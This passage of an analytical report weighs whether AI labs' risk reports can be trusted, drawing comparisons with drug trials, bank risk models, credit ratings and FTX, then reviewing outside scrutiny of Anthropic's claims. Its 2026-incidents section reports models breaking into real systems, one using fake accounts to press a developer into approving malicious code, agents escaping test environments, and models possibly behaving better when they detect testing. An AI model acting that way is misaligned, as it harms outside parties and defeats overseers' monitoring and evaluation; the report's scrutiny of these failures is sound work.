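Drug trials have agreed endpoints, the outcomes that decide whether a treatment worked. Most antidepressant trials count the patients whose score on a standard depression scale falls by at least half. Oostrom could therefore compare trials by different companies over several decades. AI labs have not agreed on how to measure whether a model could deceive its overseers or help someone make a weapon. A drug also stays the same molecule while it is on sale, but a lab may replace a model within months, before outsiders have repeated many of the lab's tests.

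The FDA also receives a company's plans before its trials start and the data once they finish. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* notes that this lets researchers know about a trial even if nobody published it, and makes it harder for companies to manipulate the analysis. Turner could count missing trials only because the agency had a record of them. No regulator has a complete list of the tests frontier labs have run, so nobody can yet calculate how far the labs' published results differ from the full set. The bias could be smaller than in the drug industry or much larger.

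AI models are easier to check than drugs in one respect. An outside researcher can run many public tests on a released model within days, while an independent drug trial needs hundreds of patients and often takes years.

The direction of the bias is also less predictable for AI labs. The maker of an antidepressant almost always wants a trial to show a large benefit, while the result a lab would prefer depends on its audience and its politics. Readers therefore can't use Oostrom's 49% to correct the results in a system card.

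Officials can also wait longer for evidence about most drugs than about AI catastrophes. They could let biosimilars onto the market and track patients who switched to them, and they could inspect a pharmacy after the first infections. The labs' most serious warnings are about catastrophes that have not happened, and a government that waited for an AI equivalent of the 2012 outbreak might not be able to limit the damage in the same way.

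## What banks' risk reports and lobbying show

Large banks, like frontier labs, use their own tests to assess the risks they report to regulators. A bank estimates how much it might lose on its trades and how many of its borrowers will fail to repay. Researchers can compare those estimates with what happened afterwards to measure how much banks understate risk and when they do it most.

### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

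Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Banks generally find it an expensive way to fund themselves, so they prefer to hold less. Under Basel I, the international rules of 1988, an ordinary loan to a company required the same capital however risky the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the requirement from their own estimates if supervisors approved their models, as regulators had already let them use their own models for trading risk. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year.

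A bank saves money when it lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default. Suppose a bank lends $100 million and must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan's risk-weighted value. In an example from *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), cutting the estimated chance of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight from 90% to 75%. The bank then needs $6 million of capital instead of $7.2 million, although the borrower is no safer.

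### Trading losses above the banks' own forecasts

A bank reports its trading business's value at risk, often defined as the one-day loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A riskier portfolio should have a higher value at risk, but losses should still exceed it only once in a hundred days. If they exceed it much more often, the bank has probably underestimated its risk.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these excess losses at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks. From 2002 to 2013, the banks averaged 0.54 a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate forecasts would produce, but the rate changed greatly during that period.

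| Period | Excess losses per bank each quarter |
| --- | --- |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The banks were too cautious in calm years and far too optimistic during the financial crisis. Sudden market turmoil could explain much of this, even if no bank deliberately understated its risk. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter and controlled for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the following quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall was associated with 4.35 more. They estimate that a bank this short of capital understated its trading risk by roughly 20%.

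The penalties for bad forecasts provided another test. A bank with five or more excess losses in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank just below that limit has a strong reason to be careful, while one that expects to exceed it anyway has less to lose from another bad forecast. Banks just above the limit averaged 2.48 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those just below. The size of this difference is uncertain because the whole group above the limit had only 24 observations, and some of those banks may have had worse models.

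A bank can lower its reported value at risk without falsifying data. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that reported risk depended on the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data used. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. An AI developer has a similar choice when it decides how many attempts to allow a model in a test.

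In January 2012, one of JPMorgan Chase's offices was exceeding its risk limits. The bank adopted a new model that cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, a US Senate investigation later reported. The office went on to lose about $6.2 billion.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Banks that share a loan to one company should arrive at similar estimates of its chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same loans. The 2014 version covered 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for its loans, while another's averaged 69% above. Across whole loan portfolios, the estimates of banks with low and high capital differed by as much as one percentage point.

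Capital mattered most for large loans, risky loans and loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Risk estimates from banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged. This suggests that those banks set rates using information that they left out of their reports to regulators.

The comparison does not show which bank was right, because a bank with plenty of capital might be too cautious. Disagreement between banks is also weak evidence on its own that they shade their estimates. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks differed substantially in their estimates, but that only a few were systematically high or low. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link such differences to the banks' models and private information as well as their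 incentives.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' default estimates with actual defaults. It covers 45 German banks that moved their loans to the Basel II models one portfolio at a time. During the change, a company could have loans from two banks, with the capital requirement depending on the bank's estimate for only one of the loans. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them.

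Between 2008 and 2012, loans under the new system had an average estimated default rate of 1.8%, compared with 2.6% for the banks' other loans, but they defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, so the banks seem to have recognised the risk when pricing them. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

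The models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, but their estimates of default risk were still too low. A lab's test could have the same weakness if it correctly showed that one AI model was more dangerous than another but wrongly put both below the danger threshold.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When the banks moved existing loans to the new system, they did not lower their estimates for those loans, and the error was larger for loans they made after the reform. A model may have become less reliable once the bank had a reason to want low estimates, even if nobody set out to deceive the regulator.

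In all of these studies, banks shaded their risk estimates most when a low estimate was most valuable to them. They shaded more when they were short of capital and when the trades or loans in question were a large part of their business. A frontier lab is in a similar position when a test result could delay an important release, especially if a competitor has just released a stronger model. Its reports deserve a more careful reading at such times, regardless of what advocacy it funds.

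### When the rated company pays for the rating

Hiring an outside judge may not remove the conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay. S&P used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P changed its fees, after which the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, and only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

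A higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies share more private information with an agency they pay. In the same period, agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. These results do not rule out some favouritism, because an agency could learn more about all its clients and still rate the most valuable ones more generously. Better information alone would not obviously raise ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest.

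CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that credit ratings paid for by investors may favour the positions those investors already hold, although sophisticated investors in the rated company can limit the bias. An AI evaluator paid by a developer's critics could likewise have a reason to find danger.

### Whether lobbying predicts riskier conduct

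Studies of bank lobbying are closer to the question about AI developers because they compare the behavior of politically active companies with that of their competitors. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) matched federal lobbying reports with mortgage data on almost 9,000 American lenders. In the years before the 2008 crisis, lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their loan-to-income ratios were higher by about 0.15, or 8% of the average ratio of 1.97. In 2008, late payments were more common in cities where these lenders had expanded fastest.

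Lenders that lobbied on unrelated financial subjects did not make larger loans relative to borrowers' income. The link between lobbying and larger loans therefore seems to involve what a lender wanted from the government, not just whether it lobbied. When states passed laws against abusive lending, lenders that spent more on lobbying cut their loans relative to income more than other lenders did. This suggests that they had been taking more risk and had more to lose from regulation.

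Lenders that lobbied more also increased the proportion of loans they sold to investors more quickly. A lender with unusual confidence in its loans would have had reason to keep them, so the sales cast some doubt on whether these lenders sincerely believed the loans were safe, although they might have. A developer that says it opposes AI rules because its models are safe can be judged similarly by whether it accepts liability for harm they cause.

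Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that American regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert reports that these banks also had a 12% higher risk of default and an almost 50% lower return on assets. Lambert thinks these results fit regulatory capture better than the explanation that sound banks lobbied to give regulators useful information, but does not rule out some role for information. If AI regulators behaved the same way, a lack of penalties against a politically active lab would be weak evidence that its reports were accurate.

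Lobbying may not have caused any of the risky behaviour. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 lenders are reckless and 800 are careful. Half of the reckless lenders lobby because strict rules would hurt them most, but only a tenth of the careful ones do. About 56% of the lenders that lobby are then reckless, compared with 12% of the rest, even though lobbying changed nobody's conduct. Igan and colleagues warn that risky lenders may have been more likely to lobby in the first place. Lambert used statistical methods meant to account for this, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

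The correlation would still help someone decide which lender to trust. In the example, learning that a lender lobbies should raise the estimated chance that it is reckless from 20% to 56%. But banning lobbying would not make any of the lenders more careful.

The mortgage lenders' aims were closer to those of AI investors who fund opposition to regulation than to those of a lab that funds support for it. A company that plans to take large risks has less reason to ask for strict rules, so a lab that lobbies for them might be more careful than average. There are too few frontier developers to estimate either relationship for AI as these economists did for banks.

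### Sam Bankman-Fried's support for regulation

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows why support for regulation should not be treated as proof of honesty. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, made about $40 million in publicly reported political donations before the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats and groups that supported them. He also backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill to give the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) more power over crypto exchanges. Some people in the industry complained that the bill would damage decentralised exchanges, where people trade through software without a company as intermediary, and would leave FTX with less competition.

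In May 2022, Bankman-Fried told the House Agriculture Committee that FTX's risk controls were better than those of conventional exchanges. FTX's system checked customers' collateral around the clock and automatically began selling their positions if the collateral fell too low. In a policy document published that year, FTX said it generally kept customers' assets separate from its own.

Evidence at Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial contradicted this account. Gary Wang, an FTX co-founder, testified that its software exempted Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, from automatic selling. Alameda could also withdraw up to $65 billion that it did not have, and so could spend other customers' deposits. He also testified that the figure FTX displayed for its insurance fund was false. An accounting professor testifying for the prosecution traced customers' money to political donations, among other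 uses.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The judge put customers' losses at $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors had dropped a separate charge about campaign donations because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas, so the jury did not rule on it. However, two of his former colleagues pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences.

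Bankman-Fried's advocacy for regulation was a much less costly signal than it appeared, because he funded it partly with other people's money and ignored the safeguards he recommended. After FTX collapsed, he agreed with a Vox reporter that his public support for regulation had been mostly PR.

At the May 2022 hearing, Terrence Duffy, head of the exchange operator CME Group, opposed FTX's plan to trade derivatives without the usual brokers, arguing that it would endanger the market. CME stood to lose business to FTX, and his objections did not concern Alameda's secret privileges. Still, like some of the drug companies' petitions, his warning was worth checking.

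Supervision was a better guide to whether an FTX business was sound than Bankman-Fried's politics were. The CFTC already supervised FTX's American derivatives exchange, which had to keep customers' money separate from its own. The exchange remained solvent when most of the group went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried controlled the exchange as well as the bankrupt companies, so his character cannot explain the difference.

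The FTX fraud shows that a dishonest company can support regulation, but one case can't show how often this happens. FTX's conduct was also much worse than that of the banks in the risk-model studies. The banks mostly seem to have made optimistic choices within rules that gave them discretion, while FTX lied about facts that an inspector with access to its code and accounts could have checked.

### Jamie Dimon and the banks' "moat"

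People who suspect large companies of welcoming regulation sometimes cite a remark attributed to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. According to a Citigroup analyst's note about a meeting with him in early 2013, Dimon expected new financial rules to cost the bank money but also to make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market, which would widen JPMorgan's "moat".

Dimon had not campaigned for those rules. In 2011 he publicly questioned Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, about their combined cost, and he called the new international capital rules anti-American. So a company can expect to gain an advantage from a rule it opposed. Dimon also had a reason to stress the benefits, because he was speaking to an analyst who wrote for investors.

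The German loan study offers firmer evidence that complicated rules can favour large companies. Only the largest banks adopted the Basel II models, because approval was expensive and required a sophisticated system for managing risk. The models lowered these banks' capital requirements, so they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. An AI law could have a similar effect if it excused developers with approved in-house testing from other checks.

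### Why AI risk reports are harder to test

Banks have a more direct incentive to report low risk than AI labs do. Under Basel II, a higher risk estimate immediately raises a bank's capital requirement, while California's SB 53 does not charge a lab more for reporting a more dangerous model. Labs would have a stronger incentive to report low risk if a law let officials block a model because of its test results, so the bank studies would be more relevant to such a law than to the disclosure rules now in force.

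Loan defaults and trading losses are also frequent enough to expose many bad estimates. If a bank's losses exceed its value at risk on three days in a hundred instead of one, it should have about seven or eight excess losses in a year of 250 trading days rather than the two or three that accurate forecasts would produce, and a regulator can notice the difference, though not always in time.

AI catastrophes do not provide such a record. Suppose a lab reports that its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the report were right and 90% if the true annual chance were 1%. Ten years without one would therefore be very little evidence about whether the lab had understated the danger tenfold.

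Even the banks' much richer record gave little warning of how badly their forecasts would fail in the financial crisis. An AI developer could similarly have a good record under ordinary conditions and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

Labs make some claims about common events, such as how often a safeguard blocks a harmful request. Outsiders with enough access can compare those claims with what happens after release. If the safeguard fails much more often than the lab predicted, readers have reason to doubt the lab's estimates of rarer dangers too. If it works as predicted, the lab's claims about that safeguard deserve more trust, but its claims about catastrophes that nobody has observed deserve only a little more.

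## How the labs' claims have fared under outside examination

Outsiders have tested some of the labs' narrower claims, most of them Anthropic's, but nobody can check a lab's estimate of a rare catastrophe against experience, the way economists checked the banks' default forecasts. Anthropic's warnings about what its models can do to computer systems have held up fairly well. Outside reviewers have been less impressed by its reassurances. They mostly accepted the conclusions, but often for reasons other than Anthropic's.

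### Whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so few people could test its claim that the model was dangerous. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes the model as having found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to the charge that his own video about the model had been too alarmist, and said he was 50/50.

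In June, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together, finding a weakness in software and exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack.

To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Mythos Preview's leap was therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

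Some of the disagreement came from people talking about different versions of the model. An early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the gap between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and people who search harder will find more even with an older model.

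Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is a heavily audited code library, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious.

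The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on challenges in which a model hunts for hidden data, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, the technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic's warning about hospitals and the energy grid depends partly on how well hospitals and grid operators defend their systems, so AISI's tests did not settle whether the warning was right.

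Neither assessor is fully independent of the labs. AISI relies on their cooperation for early access to models. Epoch AI has received much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. OpenAI has also paid Epoch AI to build a mathematics benchmark, and Anthropic supplied some of the scores in Epoch AI's index. Still, AISI ran its own tests and also found a real advance in carrying out attacks, so if Anthropic exaggerated, it was about finding flaws.

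### The cyber-espionage report

The evidence for Anthropic's earlier warning is weaker. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

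LeCun's accusation was mainly about motive. Some security researchers made a better objection, that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Without these traces, outsiders had to trust Anthropic about who the attackers were and how much of the work the AI had done.

Anthropic made the attack seem less impressive by reporting that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work. A company interested only in frightening legislators would have had little reason to mention this. AISI's later tests make it more plausible that AI could do most of the work in such a campaign, but they do not confirm that it did so in 2025.

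### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can test a claim that a model is dangerous by getting it to do the dangerous thing. A claim that a model is safe is harder to test, because a model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly later. The best outside evidence on Anthropic's safety claims comes from the non-profit evaluator METR, which has reviewed several of the company's reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier Claude models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited.

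In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

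In its next assessment, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models misbehaved.

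Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and its training against misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

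That last doubt weakens Anthropic's case most, because readers have little reason to be reassured by a low-risk finding from a method that often misses high risks.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability also goes out of date quickly. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and Anthropic had released two newer versions of Mythos by the end of November. Applying METR's October verdict to those versions requires evidence that they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that the safeguards have improved.

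METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Because of these examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose a reader of the public version would estimate that monitoring catches 95% of harmful actions, but would lower that estimate to 80% after seeing the withheld examples. Without them, the reader would expect 5 in 100 harmful actions to go undetected, when the better estimate is 20. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they might help someone evade the monitors. But leaving them out still made the company look safer, and the public knows this only because METR disclosed it.

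Redactions were a larger problem in November. After getting much wider access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), it found that the company was developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year, even though Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

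Readers cannot check most of the evidence for that result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information secret might slow a dangerous race, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily have given readers a clear answer.

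Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's ties to the labs are too close for it to act as a check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, some of whom work in the same building. It takes no cash from labs for evaluations but accepts free use of their models for research. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR grew out of, as well as a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. METR has only about 35 employees. It was not paid for its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

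These ties are a reason to look for leniency in METR's reviews. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, but it accepted the main conclusion about risk in all four of these reviews. The conclusion may have been right each time, or METR may have found it awkward to reject. METR's criticism is therefore more convincing than its agreement, because its ties would have made criticism harder.

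### Failures that came to light in 2026

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in its safeguards. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Constantin reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so finding those requests later required going back to the raw transcripts.

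Anthropic later used another model to search those exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. The filters were still off when Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, although an outsider testing the public version of Claude at the time would have found them working.

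Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses Anthropic's account of an episode in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Such admissions are easy to believe, but they also give readers reason to doubt the reassuring conclusions Anthropic had reached before it found the problems.

The incidents that drew the most attention from legislators happened during tests of hacking skill. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) made this case public on 9 September, about eight months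 after it happened but within weeks of its discovery.

In all four cases, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four tests. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

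Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who points to a letter the company sent to Congress. In it, Anthropic blamed the configuration error and said the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better.

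Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledged a security failure and two problems with the models themselves, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. So Anthropic's letter to legislators was more reassuring than its own analysis supported, even though the company was campaigning for regulation at the time. A wish to protect its reputation explains the letter better than a wish to frighten Congress into passing a law.

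AISI disclosed a further incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could be the reason, but the newer models might also have noticed that they were being tested, which would make good results in later tests much weaker evidence of safety.

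Labs with other political positions had similar incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside systems. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The companies may have known about these break-ins before the public did. Counting disclosed incidents would be a poor way to rank the labs, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts is likely to find more incidents than one that searches fewer.

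### Whether the labs' politics predict how well they report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI rules, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the labs. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival.

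The grades follow the labs' politics only loosely. Anthropic, which had lobbied for state laws, scored highest, but OpenAI received the same letter grade a few months after supporting a moratorium on such laws. xAI did badly although Elon Musk had supported SB 1047. Musk was also an early donor to FLI, though its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Musk's donor connection doesn't seem to have helped xAI.

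FLI's own politics are a bigger concern, because its index grades companies partly on how they engage with safety legislation. A lab that supports such laws can get a better grade without improving its tests or its reports. Any analysis of whether political stance predicts candour should exclude that part of the score.

The timing of system cards is a narrower measure, but it doesn't depend on a grader's politics. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before its card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Anthropic usually published its cards on the day of release. This pattern fits the idea that labs which want regulation report more promptly, but it could also reflect the kind of staff and customers Anthropic attracts.

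Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed state laws but still admitted an outside evaluator. Along with Anthropic, they took part in a pilot assessment that METR began in February 2026, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally.

These comparisons cover too few labs to establish much. If politics had nothing to do with the quality of reporting, the strongest supporter of regulation among five labs would still rank first by chance one time in five. If two of the five supported regulation, they would take the top two places one time in ten. Grading the same companies every year doesn't solve the problem, because their other differences remain. A larger sample would have to include smaller developers, few of which test for catastrophic risks or spend much on politics.

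### When labs revise their own promises

A safety claim often depends on a promise, such as a commitment not to release a model above some threshold without better safeguards. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Calvin complains that version 3, from early 2026, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

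Anthropic released further versions of the policy on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, according to the history it publishes alongside marked-up copies of the changes. The August risk report also used updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold may be better than the old one, but readers need to know which version a lab used before comparing its results with earlier ones.

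Other labs have also allowed themselves to do less on safety. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and it stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of danger. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, however, it broadened its framework to cover harmful manipulation and the risk that a model might resist being shut down.

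These three companies have taken different positions on AI laws, but all of them have loosened or qualified their promises in response to similar competition, so their politics are a poor explanation for the changes. Amodei defends Anthropic's revisions as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right that a rule written in 2023 would fit the models of 2026 badly. But a promise is a weaker sign of sincerity when the company has reserved the right to loosen it.

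## How readers and officials respond to evidence from an interested party

Unlike METR, most readers of a lab's safety report can't ask to see the internal version. They have to use what they know about the company to decide how much to discount the report. Experiments with doctors and paid advisers, and records of how federal agencies make rules, give some idea of how well people do this.

### Doctors and company-funded trials

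In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how much doctors discount a trial because of who paid for it. They invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote nine trial summaries for each. The summaries combined three levels of rigour with three versions of the funding statement: no statement, funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or funding from a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Every trial reported a statistically significant benefit of similar size.

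Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* describes the design and results of a study in which researchers approached 503 doctors and a little over half took part. Each doctor read one summary for each of three drugs, and the three summaries together covered every level of rigour and every funding statement.

The doctors generally recognised the better trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs they supported. But compared with no funding statement, company funding reduced the odds that a doctor considered a trial highly rigorous by 37%, the odds of confidence in its results by 29% and the odds of willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. If half the doctors would have prescribed a drug when the summary listed no funding, about 40% would have done so when it listed company funding. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe after a company's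 trial as after an NIH trial.

MDedge quotes the researchers' finding that this scepticism affected high-rigour and low-rigour trials similarly. The researchers worried that it could keep doctors from acting on good evidence. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended the doctors, while Science-Based Medicine described their scepticism as about right or slightly excessive.

The doctors made a fairly clear mistake in judging a described design less rigorous because a company had funded the trial. Funding should have had little effect on that judgment, because a trial's methods don't get worse when a company pays for them. The doctors' lower confidence in the results is easier to defend, because a company may have left its unfavourable trials unpublished. The experiment can't show whether they lowered their confidence by the right amount, because the drugs did not exist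 and had no true effect to compare with their judgments.

Later experiments found weaker reactions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding had no detectable effect on how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, although their stated attitudes to the industry suggested it would. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence, but a modest effect remains possible.

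Kesselheim's study may have made funding unusually noticeable, because each doctor saw all three funding statements side by side. The participants also knew, according to NEJM, that the study was about funding disclosure. Doctors who read a single summary on a busy day might give less thought to who funded the research. Similarly, readers who say they distrust AI companies could still take a system card's figures at face value.

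### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Unlike a published trial, an adviser's advice can change in response to the recipient's suspicion. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could leave the person receiving the advice worse off.

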